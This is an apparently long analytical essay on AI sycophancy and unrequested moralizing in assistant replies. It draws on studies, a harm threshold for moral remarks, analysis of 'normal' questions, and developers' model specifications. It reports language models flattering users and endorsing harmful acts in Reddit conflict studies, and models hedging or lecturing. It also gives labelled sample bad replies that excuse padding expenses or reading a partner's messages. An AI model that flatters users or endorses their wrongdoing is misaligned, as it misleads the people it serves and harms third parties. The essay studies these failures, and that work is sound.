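These behaviors are not always faults. Comfort is often what a person needs, and the indirect phrasing counted as sycophancy here resembles the polite style that Cox and colleagues found most persuasive. Accepting the question's assumptions is the behavior most like implying approval by staying silent, but most human advisers did that too. Accepting an assumption matters when the assumption is dangerous. One user, who had had some bad falls and near misses with cars while longboarding, wanted to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser replied that the fear was healthy.

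The researchers also used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. When the top comment blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. One poster found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top comment explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins.

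A later part of the benchmark presents the same conflict twice, once from each party's point of view, and checks whether the model sides with the narrator both times. This test doesn't depend on Reddit's verdict being right. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, sided with both parties less often. Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from chat interfaces with those from the programming interfaces researchers normally use, and as its title indicates, the two differ.

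*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and then measured the effect on users. Human advisers had endorsed what the person was doing in 39% of the advice requests where they took a clear position. The models' average endorsement rate was 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The paper compares this with 0% for humans, but the human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. Individual readers would surely have sided with some of the posters.

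The models also endorsed harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The median model took a position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about such acts, which implies that it explicitly endorsed about 10% of them and stayed neutral on more than three quarters. How sycophantic these models are therefore depends heavily on how users interpret a neutral reply. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that when someone states a view and asks what to do, suggestions without any pushback can serve as implicit approval.

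The researchers recruited 2,405 Americans for three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the other replies.

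| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author reliably changed these effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Post-training on such preferences can make a model sycophantic.

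This is good evidence against telling people they are right when they aren't, but weaker evidence for volunteering moral remarks. Every participant received either approval or disagreement, so we can't tell what a neutral reply would have done or how much of the gap came from the disagreement. Also, someone who describes a conflict and asks who was at fault has requested a judgment, so giving an honest one isn't moralizing. The 2025 version adds an exploratory finding that is more relevant to unrequested remarks. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. An assistant can mention the other person without judging anyone.

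An assistant can be kind without approving. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. They sent each post three times, once with no special instructions, once with an instruction to reply as a close friend and once with an instruction to reply as a therapist. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default, but the friend replies agreed more with the user's view of events and the therapist replies agreed less. Across all the replies, how much the model soothed the user was almost unrelated to how much it agreed.

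Users may not notice the difference. Ordinary readers spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of agreement that two clinically trained annotators both marked. They also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. The sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as agreement. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on user ratings to detect when an assistant endorses something it shouldn't.

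### Measuring how much models moralize

In 2024, models often passed judgment without being asked. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) sent 2,016 statements of intent to six models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The statements were based on about a hundred actions, from helping coworkers to lying to a boyfriend, and none included a request for an opinion. Peterson scored each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1), and subtracted the score for the opposite action. The results predicted 234 people's moral ratings of the same actions well, with correlations from 0.65 for Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5.

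Peterson describes a trade-off between reticence and alignment, because a model that doesn't react can't match people's moral reactions. When users said they planned to promote or oppose a news outlet, Claude 3 Sonnet praised or criticized them only 35% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-3.5. It reacted to ethical actions about as often as the other models did. Its attempts at neutrality could also fail. When a user wrote that they were overwhelmed and were "just gonna be a feminist", Claude disclaimed any strong opinion about feminism and then recommended healthier ways to cope, such as counseling.

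More recent evidence seems to point the other way. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted how often seven expressions of obligation, including "should", "have to" and "must", appeared in the replies that Cheng and colleagues had collected. People used these expressions 47.9 times per 10,000 words when giving personal advice and 51.0 times when judging conflicts. All eleven models used them less, between 13.0 and 33.5 times. Hart and colleagues think the main reason is that models learn largely from formal writing, where "should" and "have to" are rarer than in casual messages. But in news-style stories and answers to questions, models used "must" and "need to" slightly more than people did.

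A user may see as many expressions of obligation in a model's reply as in a person's, despite the model's lower rate per word, because the models' replies were longer. They averaged about 345 words and the people's about 124, even after Hart and colleagues dropped human replies of under 50 words. By a rough calculation, a person's reply contained about 0.6 of these expressions on average, and a model's between 0.4 and 1.2, depending on the model.

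The expressions also don't reliably indicate moral judgment. "You should save the file first" is practical advice, "you must be tired" is a guess, and "I had to laugh" is neither. "It may be worth reflecting on why you're asking" contains none of the seven expressions but is still moralizing. Peterson's scoring instructions gave "However, it's important to consider..." as an example of criticism, and a word count would miss that too. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the same form can serve different purposes, and present their result as a finding about style.

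Asking a language model to find the moralizing may not solve the problem. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked people and GPT-4o to rate how strongly everyday sentences expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. Adding a phrase such as "must" or "should" raised the average human rating from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. A model that judges this way would flag advice that someone "should" carry an umbrella but miss the remark about trust, which has no such phrase.

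Chi and colleagues' categories come closer, because they describe what a reply does. The two models that labeled the replies found one of these categories, gentle pushback on the user's moral framing, in at least 68% of GPT-5.6's answers. About half of those answers were to people who were only venting. GPT-5.6 plainly pushed back readily, though some of the pushback may have been welcome or necessary.

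### A threshold for speaking unasked

An assistant should normally answer the question and stop. Whether it should add a moral remark depends on how severe the harm would be, who would bear it and whether the person already knows about it. If *p* is the chance that a remark prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of irritating or insulting people who didn't need the remark, then speaking does more good than harm when

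*p* × *H* > *c*

An unrequested moral remark is unlikely to prevent harm when nothing suggests that the person is about to do something harmful, and even less likely to when they have already considered the harm. An assistant should therefore just answer a bare question about how common cheating is. If the possible harm is very large, a remark can be worth making despite the small chance that it helps, even to someone who already knows about the harm. Who would bear the harm also matters, because adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives but not with other people's.

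| Likely harm | The person seems unaware of it | The person clearly knows |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| Serious, but only to the person asking | State the risk as a fact | Say nothing |
| Moderate, to someone else | Mention the effect on them | Say nothing |
| Serious, to someone else | Explain the harm and what the person owes them | Say once, plainly, that it is wrong |

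The second row does not apply to someone in danger of suicide, because they need help whether or not they know the risk, and a moral judgment would be cruel.

The case of the man with syphilis belongs in the bottom row. The assistant should give him the figure he asked for and tell him that his wife needs to know now so that she can get tested. If a driver asks how many people read texts while driving, the assistant should give a number, but if the driver mentions being on the highway at that moment, it should first tell them to put the phone down.

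A harder case is a woman who asks for a quiet restaurant where she can meet her boyfriend without her husband finding out. The deception may hurt her husband badly, and some people would want the assistant to say so. But she obviously knows she is deceiving him, and a chatbot's disapproval is unlikely to change her mind. The assistant should recommend a restaurant. It can keep quiet about the deception without excusing it, so it should not add that lots of people have affairs.

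A justified moral remark should usually come after the answer, take a sentence or two, and concern the person who would be harmed rather than the user's character. Cox and colleagues' results favor a polite tone for everyday matters. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people complied with a direct request more often when it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. Such a reminder would suit a remark about a friend's privacy better than one about syphilis.

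Any such threshold depends on the developer's moral judgment, because someone at the company has to decide which harms are serious. Some may object to this, but a ban on all unrequested remarks would also depend on the developer's moral judgment. Such a ban would go further than the rules against lecturing that some developers have published, and a company that adopted it would be deciding that sparing the husband a moment's discomfort matters more than his wife's health.

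The threshold can at least limit how much the developer's own morality shapes the assistant's remarks. People with very different moral views agree that it is wrong to expose a wife to syphilis without telling her, but they disagree about whether eating meat wrongs animals or abortion wrongs a fetus. A developer with firm views on either question could use the bottom row of the table to justify unrequested remarks, for example under every recipe for roast chicken. When people seriously disagree about whether an act has a victim at all, the assistant should wait until someone asks before making a moral remark.

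This restriction can keep an assistant silent about real harm, because the people who deny that there is a victim can be wrong. In Virginia in 1850, an assistant that followed it might have helped a slaveholder draft a bill of sale without comment. A developer then who saw that slavery was wrong would have had good reason to break the rule, but so would every developer today who feels equally sure about something and is mistaken, and their assistants talk to millions of people. The restriction covers only unrequested remarks, so if the slaveholder had asked whether he was doing wrong, the assistant should have told him that he was.

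## Working out which question the person asked, and answering it

An assistant needs to know what a person is asking before it can tell whether a moral remark is unrequested. "What share of drivers read texts at the wheel?" is clear, but many everyday questions are ambiguous. "Is it normal to...?" can mean "Is it common?" or "Is it all right?" "Is it OK to...?" can be about a rule, other people's reactions, safety or morality. "Do people...?" looks like a request for a fact, but the person may be hoping for permission. "Should I...?" is a request for advice, but the person may want to know what would serve them best or what they owe to others.

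People often ask assistants such questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations were requests for advice about what the person should do in their own life. That count excluded requests for information or general opinions, so it probably misses many questions that begin with "Is it normal to...?"

### "Normal" mixes the average with the ideal

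In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. A third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave a "normal" amount. The table shows the mean answers for six of the quantities.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
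| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 35% | 3.5% | 16% |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Participants thought that about a third of students cheat on an exam, but that about a sixth would be normal. Tax cheating was one of the six exceptions.

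Some of the "normal" amounts may describe the typical person rather than lean toward the ideal, as may GPT-4's answers in Sivaprasad and colleagues' tests. If that were the whole explanation, the "normal" amount should not be higher than the average when the ideal is higher. It was higher for exercise and vegetables, but not for books or cleaning the home, so the survey results are inconclusive.

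A second experiment is more convincing because Bear and Knobe controlled the data participants saw. They showed participants 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar", each with a grade for how well it worked, and varied which length earned the best grades. Participants then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. The normal stagnars shifted toward the best-graded length, but the average ones did not. Asking for the average kept the ideal from influencing people's answers, as it did for GPT-4 in the glubbing experiment. Wysocki (2024), in another paper called *Normality*, also found that changing either how good or how frequent something was changed people's ratings of how normal it was.

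Philosophers disagree about whether "normal" has two meanings or one. Jon Bebb argued in 2023 that there is no good reason to think it has two. If it did, it should sound odd to call two drivers "both normal" when one is normal only for owning a car with four wheels and the other only for never speeding, just as it sounds odd to say that a baseball player and a zookeeper both own a bat. Bebb thinks the sentence about the drivers sounds fine. Keller (2025), in *A new 'normal'*, finds it odd, and adds that "regular" and "standard" have the same double use. Running a red light can be normal in the sense that most drivers in a city do it, but not in the sense of being all right.

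If Keller is correct, the person asking has one of two questions in mind. If people instead have a single blended idea of the normal, as Bear and Knobe suggest, the person may not have separated the questions. Either way, an assistant should avoid using the word "normal" in its answer. "It's common" and "it's all right" are clearer than "it's normal" or "it's standard practice".

### Why the person mentioned it

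In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey more than their words literally mean. He observed that people in a conversation usually expect each other to cooperate, which includes giving enough information, having evidence for it and staying relevant. Suppose a stranded driver says, "I am out of petrol", and a passerby replies that there is a garage around the corner. The passerby hasn't said that the garage is open, but mentioning it would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open. Grice called such an inference an implicature.

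A statistic can acquire a meaning in the same way. If someone asks whether it is OK to read texts at the wheel and the assistant replies only that 38% of drivers do, the person can reason as follows:

1. I asked whether it was OK, and the assistant gave me a percentage.
2. I have no reason to think that it is avoiding my question.
3. The percentage would answer my question only if an act that many people do is OK.
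4. So the assistant means that it is OK.

Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. In "38% admit to it, but it's dangerous however many do it", the second clause blocks the inference at the third step. Unnecessary information can create an implicature, because hearers look for its point. In another of Grice's examples, someone reports that a friend is doing well at a bank and "hasn't been to prison yet", which suggests that the friend is dishonest. Similarly, an assistant that adds "cheating is a betrayal" to a statistic about affairs suggests that the user is cheating.

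The assistant also has to make such inferences about the user. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question, but people hear a request. "Do people really declare cash tips?" can similarly mean "Do I have to?" These inferences are less certain with a chatbot, because people may not talk to it as they talk to each other. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) applies Grice's ideas to questions that people put to language models, and acknowledges that it is assuming they apply there.

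### A procedure for answering

1. Identify the question from its wording, the details the person included and what they seem about to do.
2. Name the group that any claim about practice or approval refers to.
3. If the person asked how common something is, give the prevalence with its source and its uncertainty.
4. State what people approve of, what the law requires and what is right as separate claims. Include each one only if the person asked for it or the harm is serious enough to justify speaking unasked.
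5. Ask the person what they meant only if the possible readings would lead to different answers.

The third step helps keep the assistant from inventing numbers or shifting its estimates toward the ideal, as Sivaprasad and colleagues found models do when they estimate loosely. If the assistant has no good figure, it should say so. In Grice's example, someone who is asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France", and the listener correctly infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. A vague "some people do" from an assistant is harder to interpret, because the assistant could either not know or be reluctant to say.

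*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) counts a question as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers, and *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. So if someone asks whether it is OK to microwave fish in the office kitchen, the assistant needn't find out whether they mean the rules or their colleagues' feelings when the answer to both is "ask first". Even when the answers differ, the assistant may not need to ask which reading the person meant. *Reasoning about Intent* trains models to list up to about five readings in a single reply, each with its answer, and suggests asking when there are more. For everyday questions, two readings are usually enough. But if someone asks "Is it OK to take two of these?", the assistant needs to ask what "these" are, because a wrong guess could be dangerous.

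A clarifying question should also be clear. *What Is a Clarification?* requires each clarified version of a question to have only one answer. "Do you mean normal in general?" fails that requirement, while "Do you want to know how many people do it, or whether it's all right?" meets it.

Models don't reliably work out which question a person is asking unless told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous question when told to analyze it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. An assistant that searches for "reading partner's messages" and finds a survey may therefore report how many people do it without addressing whether they should.

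### Padding an expense claim

A user writes, "Everyone on my team adds a few miles when they claim for driving. Is it OK if I do too?" They already know what the team does and want to know whether they may do the same. They presumably mention their colleagues because they think the team's habit might count as a reason, so the assistant should say whether it does.

This reply treats common as acceptable:

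> If the whole team does it, it's basically standard practice. Keep your numbers in line with everyone else's and nobody should mind.

This one moralizes:

> Integrity means doing the right thing even when nobody is watching. Small acts of dishonesty can grow into larger ones, and every false claim erodes the trust that workplaces depend on. I'd encourage you to reflect on what kind of employee and person you want to be.

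The user asked for a judgment, so the assistant was entitled to give one. But this is a sermon about a few miles, and it doesn't even include a clear no. A better reply would be:

> No. You'd be charging your employer for miles you didn't drive, and that's dishonest even if the whole team does it. You could also lose your job over it. If people add miles because the mileage rate doesn't cover their costs, that's worth raising with your manager.

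The answer would stay the same if a second team also padded its claims, but it would change if the employer had agreed that staff could round up, because the claim would no longer deceive anyone.

### Reading a partner's messages

Another user asks only, "Is it normal to read your partner's messages?" They may have done it, they may have just found out that their partner did it to them, or they may be settling an argument with a friend. The assistant could easily reply:

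> Totally normal! Lots of people check their partner's phone, especially when something feels off. Trust your gut.

It could also go wrong in the opposite direction:

> Healthy relationships are built on trust. Before you violate your partner's privacy, ask yourself what insecurity is driving you to do this.

The first reply gives permission and feeds a suspicion that the user never mentioned. The second accuses someone who may be the injured party, and leaves out how common the behavior is. Since the two main readings have different answers and both answers are short, the assistant can give both. The survey in this reply is invented to show the form:

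> Reading a partner's messages without permission is fairly common. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults with partners, 30% said they had done it, and some others may not have admitted it. It usually isn't all right, because it invades the privacy of the partner and of whoever wrote to them. It's different if the couple has agreed to share phones.

The user may have been asking for the moral sentence here, because "normal" can mean "acceptable" as well as "common". If the user had written "What percentage of people read their partner's messages?", the assistant should have stopped after the survey.

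The conversation may get harder if the user replies that their partner has been acting strangely and deserves to have their messages read. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. One common pattern was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). The assistant can sympathize with the worry and suggest asking the partner about it, without concluding that the partner is cheating or that reading the messages has become fine.

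### A new employee and a rule

A user who started a job last week writes, "There's a rule here that we log every break over ten minutes. Do people actually do that?" New employees need to know this sort of thing, and the written rules often won't tell them. An assistant would be treating common as acceptable if it replied:

> Honestly, in most offices nobody bothers with rules like that. You'll be fine skipping it.

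It would be moralizing if it replied:

> Rules exist for a reason. As a new employee, you have a responsibility to respect your employer by following every policy, whatever others do.

The first reply also gives the wrong group. The user asked about their own workplace, and the assistant knows nothing about it, so it should admit this and point to someone who does know:

> I don't know how strictly people at your firm follow this rule. Some workplaces enforce rules like it, and in others everyone ignores them. Someone who has been on your team longer could tell you, and it's a normal question for a new person to ask. I'd log your breaks until you find out, since it takes seconds and you don't yet know who checks.

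The advice at the end is prudential. It helps the user decide what to do at the next break, which is probably why they asked.

The break log matters mainly because the employer wants it. The reply should be different when a rule protects people from harm. Suppose a newly hired nurse asks whether people really get a second nurse to check each dose of a dangerous drug. The assistant still doesn't know what happens on that ward, but it should add that the nurse should do this even if colleagues skip it, because the check protects patients from an overdose.

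### A harmless habit and a person ashamed of it

The last user writes, "I'm 41 and I talk to myself out loud when I'm alone. I'm so embarrassed about it. Is that normal?" Nobody is at risk, and the user wants to know whether something is wrong with them. Even here, an assistant can moralize, by treating the habit as a failing:

> We all have habits we're not proud of. The important thing is taking responsibility and committing to spending your time alone more mindfully.

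It can also treat common as acceptable:

> Totally normal! Everyone does it, so there's nothing wrong with it.

That reply would do this user little harm, because its conclusion is true. But "everyone does it" doesn't support the conclusion, and the same sentence would excuse padding an expense claim. The assistant can give the same comfort with a better reason:

> Yes, lots of people talk to themselves out loud. They mostly do it when they're alone, as you do, so you'd rarely see it. It doesn't hurt anyone, and it's nothing to be ashamed of.

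"Lots of people do this" is rightly comforting here because the shame probably rests on a factual mistake. People hardly ever see anyone else's private habits, so they can easily conclude that they are the only ones with theirs. Keller observes that we are often too quick to assume that something uncommon must also be defective. The user seems to have gone from "nobody else does this" to "something is wrong with me", and the frequency claim corrects the first belief. The habit is all right because it hurts nobody, not because it is common, and it would still be all right if nobody else did it. Someone with a rare but harmless habit deserves comfort too, and the assistant can give it without pretending that the habit is common.

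Assistants should be more careful with the word "normal" when the worry might be medical. *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* reports two experiments on how people decide whether a condition is a disease. Telling participants explicitly whether the condition was normal influenced their judgments substantially more than telling them how frequent it was. A person who hears "that's normal" may therefore conclude that they're healthy. Loud snoring, for example, is common, but it can be a sign of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. An assistant that knows only that many people snore should say that snoring is common and mention the symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor.

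### Customs that differ between cultures and professions

Suppose a woman asks whether it is normal for a mother to return to work three months after giving birth. In the United States many mothers do, partly because federal law guarantees eligible workers only 12 weeks of leave. In countries that pay parents to stay at home for a year, few do. If the assistant doesn't know where she lives, it can give both answers and say that leave laws help explain the difference. Without that explanation, either group of mothers could seem to have the wrong priorities.

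To report a local norm without endorsing it, the assistant should say who approves of it. A visitor who reads "Hosts in Japan expect guests to take off their shoes, and would be annoyed if they didn't" learns what to do and why. "Japan has a beautiful tradition of respect for the home" adds praise, and "the Japanese still insist on bare floors" adds a sneer. The assistant can check for a sneer by describing a familiar custom in the same words. "Americans still insist on paying the waiter's wages at the table" sounds like a complaint about tipping, so the matching sentence about shoes is probably a complaint too. The assistant should also mention any disagreement it knows of within the group, since many people who follow a custom may privately dislike it.

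Professions have customs as well, and newcomers may not realize that outsiders would object to them. A doctoral student might ask whether it is normal for the head of a laboratory to be listed as an author of a paper they contributed nothing to. The assistant could reply that this is customary in some fields and rare in others, that many journals forbid it, and that it misleads readers about who did the work. If the assistant said only "that's normal in your field," the student would not learn that following the custom could break the journal's rules.

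Some customs are harder to report neutrally because they do serious harm. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out that people in different cultures judge the same act differently, which makes it hard to choose a moral framework for an assistant that issues verdicts. The assistant could instead help users follow their own principles, but then it could become an echo chamber, and it would help a father follow his belief that honor required him to kill his daughter. Galatolo and colleagues acknowledge that any limit on which principles the assistant accepts is itself a moral position. They prefer an assistant that supplies moral considerations and leaves the decision to the user.

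That approach suits the mother deciding when to return to work, who knows her own circumstances far better than the assistant does, but it doesn't suit the father. Disagreement between cultures doesn't make all their verdicts equally good. If he asks what his community expects, the assistant should tell him plainly that killing his daughter would be murder, whatever the community expects, and tell anyone in danger where to get help.

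### Whether separate claims make replies long and evasive

Someone who asks a simple question may not want a survey, a legal note and an ethical opinion, so it is fair to object to an assistant that includes all three every time. The extra information is a nuisance, and it can also mislead. Grice pointed out that people look for a point in surplus information and may find one the speaker didn't intend.

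But an assistant can keep claims separate without including them all. The expense reply contains no statistics, and the reply about talking to oneself doesn't mention the law. The four recommended replies range from 35 to 70 words, far shorter than the average model reply that Hart and colleagues analyzed. The recommended reply about expenses is one word shorter than the sermon.

Evasiveness is a problem in current assistants. Ayad and Mitra gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was in the wrong in an everyday conflict. None of the models refused outright, but GPT-4.1 mini and two Llama models offered perspectives more often than an explicit judgment. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave a judgment, in about 65% of its replies. Some of this restraint may have been reasonable because the researchers deliberately chose conflicts that divide people, but it would not be reasonable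 in response to a question about padded expenses.

Ayad and Mitra have the opposite worry. They think moral judgment depends on values that people acquire by living in a society, so a direct verdict encourages people to think of the model as human. Galatolo and colleagues argue that moral reasoning can be valid regardless of who or what produces it, which is a good reason not to avoid verdicts altogether. The user can check "you'd be charging for miles you didn't drive" without believing that the assistant is human. A verdict without a reason would be harder to check, and people in Krügel and colleagues' experiment followed advice without reasons just as readily as advice with them.

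Separating the claims can make a reply more direct. An assistant that gives a single answer to "Is it normal?" may hedge, because "yes" sounds like approval and "no" may be false. "It's common, and it's wrong" answers both the factual and the moral question in five words. When the moral question is difficult, such as whether to report a parent for a $20 fraud, the assistant can still say directly how often people do it, if it knows, and then explain what makes the moral question hard.

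## What AI developers tell their models to do

When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude, Llama or Grok whether something is OK, the reply depends partly on the developer's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in post-training. Meta and xAI have published system prompts, which are shorter instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. All four companies discourage their models from lecturing. They differ more on what a model should do when someone wants a moral answer.

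These texts describe what the developers intend, and models can fall short of them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure the gap.

### OpenAI's rule for moral questions

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and released the newest edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition is organized around five values: serving what people actually intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition and its predecessor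 "philosophically and practically similar".

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to answer a moral question such as "Should euthanasia be legal?" by presenting relevant context, "including laws, social norms, and varying cultural perspectives", generally without taking a stance. If someone asked whether slavery should be legal, or about another fundamental human rights violation, the model was to state clearly that the practice is wrong.

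Under the first part of this rule, the model answers an "ought" question with facts about norms. Suppose it replies that euthanasia is legal in the Netherlands and Canada, that most countries forbid it, and that religious people tend to oppose it more than others do. The user has learned nothing about whether a dying person has a right to help, or whether legal euthanasia would put pressure on frail people to choose it. To reach a conclusion from the reply alone, the user has to add a premise, and the easiest one is that the majority, or the law, is probably right.

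In the same section, OpenAI also asked the model to present the strongest arguments for each position on topics with several perspectives. A model that follows both instructions gives the user moral reasons to weigh. But a model could satisfy the sentence about moral questions by surveying laws and customs, which is easier than writing a good argument.

A third category covered questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", which the model was supposed to answer directly. OpenAI's example was "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", and the right reply was "Yes, of course they should!" The model therefore had to decide whether a question was morally ambiguous before it knew whether to stay neutral, and that decision is itself a moral judgment. If it decided by checking how many people disagreed, it would have treated slavery as a matter of perspective in Virginia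 in 1850. OpenAI avoided that mistake by tying the exception to human rights, which a practice can violate no matter how many people approve of it.

OpenAI's main reason for neutrality is that forming opinions is central to people's autonomy and identity, so a model should help users explore a question without steering them to an answer. The company said it drew on ideas of scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse. It acknowledged that the principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral about things some people consider morally wrong, but said an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

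The neutrality is only a default, though. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user then asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model firmly says no, and the user may not know about the developer's instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself. Other companies' customizations of it must not introduce biases that keep users from forming informed opinions.

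OpenAI's default may have loosened since 2025. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new edition the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side could mean giving its own view or just arguing a case on request, which the 2025 edition already permitted. Under that edition, if a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate, it was supposed to give the result of an imaginary coin flip, which is worthless as advice but not deceptive.

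Two other recent changes bear on questions about what is normal. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Everyone cheats on their taxes" is often such a premise, and a model can correct it without moralizing. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the October edition, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", such as regretting an angry email, and mention them when appropriate, but leave the decision to the user. This would permit the sentence about the friend's diagnosis in the screenshot, but it gives little justification for telling an adulterer that adultery hurts people, since the adulterer has hardly overlooked that.

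Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that acting with care, in the new edition, includes considering the situation of the people affected, following the social and professional norms that apply, and producing work that others can depend on. Following norms makes sense when the model is writing a condolence letter or negotiating with someone's landlord. But it would be a mistake to conclude that whatever is customary is fine, and the instruction to consider the people affected weighs against that reading.

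### Letting popularity decide the length

The October 2025 edition contains a second instruction that mixes approval with merit. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should allocate attention to them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

Suppose that 70% of people in some country think adult children must take in a parent who can't live alone, 20% think they need only help pay for care, and 10% think they owe nothing. If an assistant gave each view space based only on how many people held it, a 500-word reply would have 350 words on the first view, 100 on the second and 50 on the third. If opinion reversed over a generation, the first view would get 50 words and the third 350, though the arguments for them had become no better or worse. A user who took length as a sign of strength would then reach a different moral conclusion because opinion had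 changed, which would be leakage.

OpenAI paired acceptance with evidential support, and on factual questions the two usually go together. Nearly all geologists accept that the Earth is very old because the evidence is overwhelming, so their agreement is a fair guide to how much space young-Earth theories deserve. Evidence matters to moral questions too, since it can show, for example, whether elderly people do better at home or in care. But when people agree on the facts and still disagree about what children owe their parents, it's unclear what evidential support would mean, and a model can easily apply only the acceptance part of the rule. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters when a view is standard among doctors but rare among patients.

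*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 version, already included the objection that popular opinion seemed to determine "attention and truth". It also included a proposal that the model explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments, especially where values conflict, instead of presenting "both sides".

Models need some rule for how much space to give each opinion, because giving them all equal space would be absurd. A model could report which view is popular in one sentence ("Most people here think children should take their parents in") and then give each serious argument the space it takes to explain. The user would learn which view is popular without the reply suggesting that it has the best arguments.

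### Independence Day, dogs and the jirga

OpenAI illustrated its 2025 rule with pairs of replies, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Three of the pairs involve the difference between what people do and what they should do.

In the first example, a user asks, "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?" The approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and talks about honoring history, enjoying time with family and appreciating a country's freedoms. The rejected reply says celebrating can be an opportunity to reflect on the work that remains for marginalized communities. OpenAI objects that this implies there's a correct way to celebrate. The objection is fair, because the user wanted to know whether celebrating was wrong and the reply suggested how they should do it.

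The approved reply still gives a moral verdict, "Absolutely!" The verdict is reasonable, because a barbecue wrongs nobody, but the reply supports it by praising the holiday, which is a reason to enjoy the day and doesn't quite show that celebrating is permissible. Someone who asked whether it was OK *not* to celebrate should get an equally quick yes, but a model that had learned to say "Absolutely!" to whatever most of the neighbors do might hesitate. OpenAI gives a better reason in another example, where a user asks whether it's okay to read erotica with his wife. The approved answer is yes, as long as it feels consensual and comfortable to both of them, a condition that would matter just as much if no other couple read erotica together.

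The second user asks, "Is it better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder?" The approved reply mentions that adopting can save a life and reduce overpopulation, but it mostly discusses which option suits the buyer, based on factors such as price, temperament and known health history. The rejected reply first says that adoption "is often considered the better choice" and then describes animals killed in crowded shelters and breeders who put profit before welfare. OpenAI calls the rejected reply's tone overly moralistic and says it may alienate people who have valid reasons for going to a breeder.

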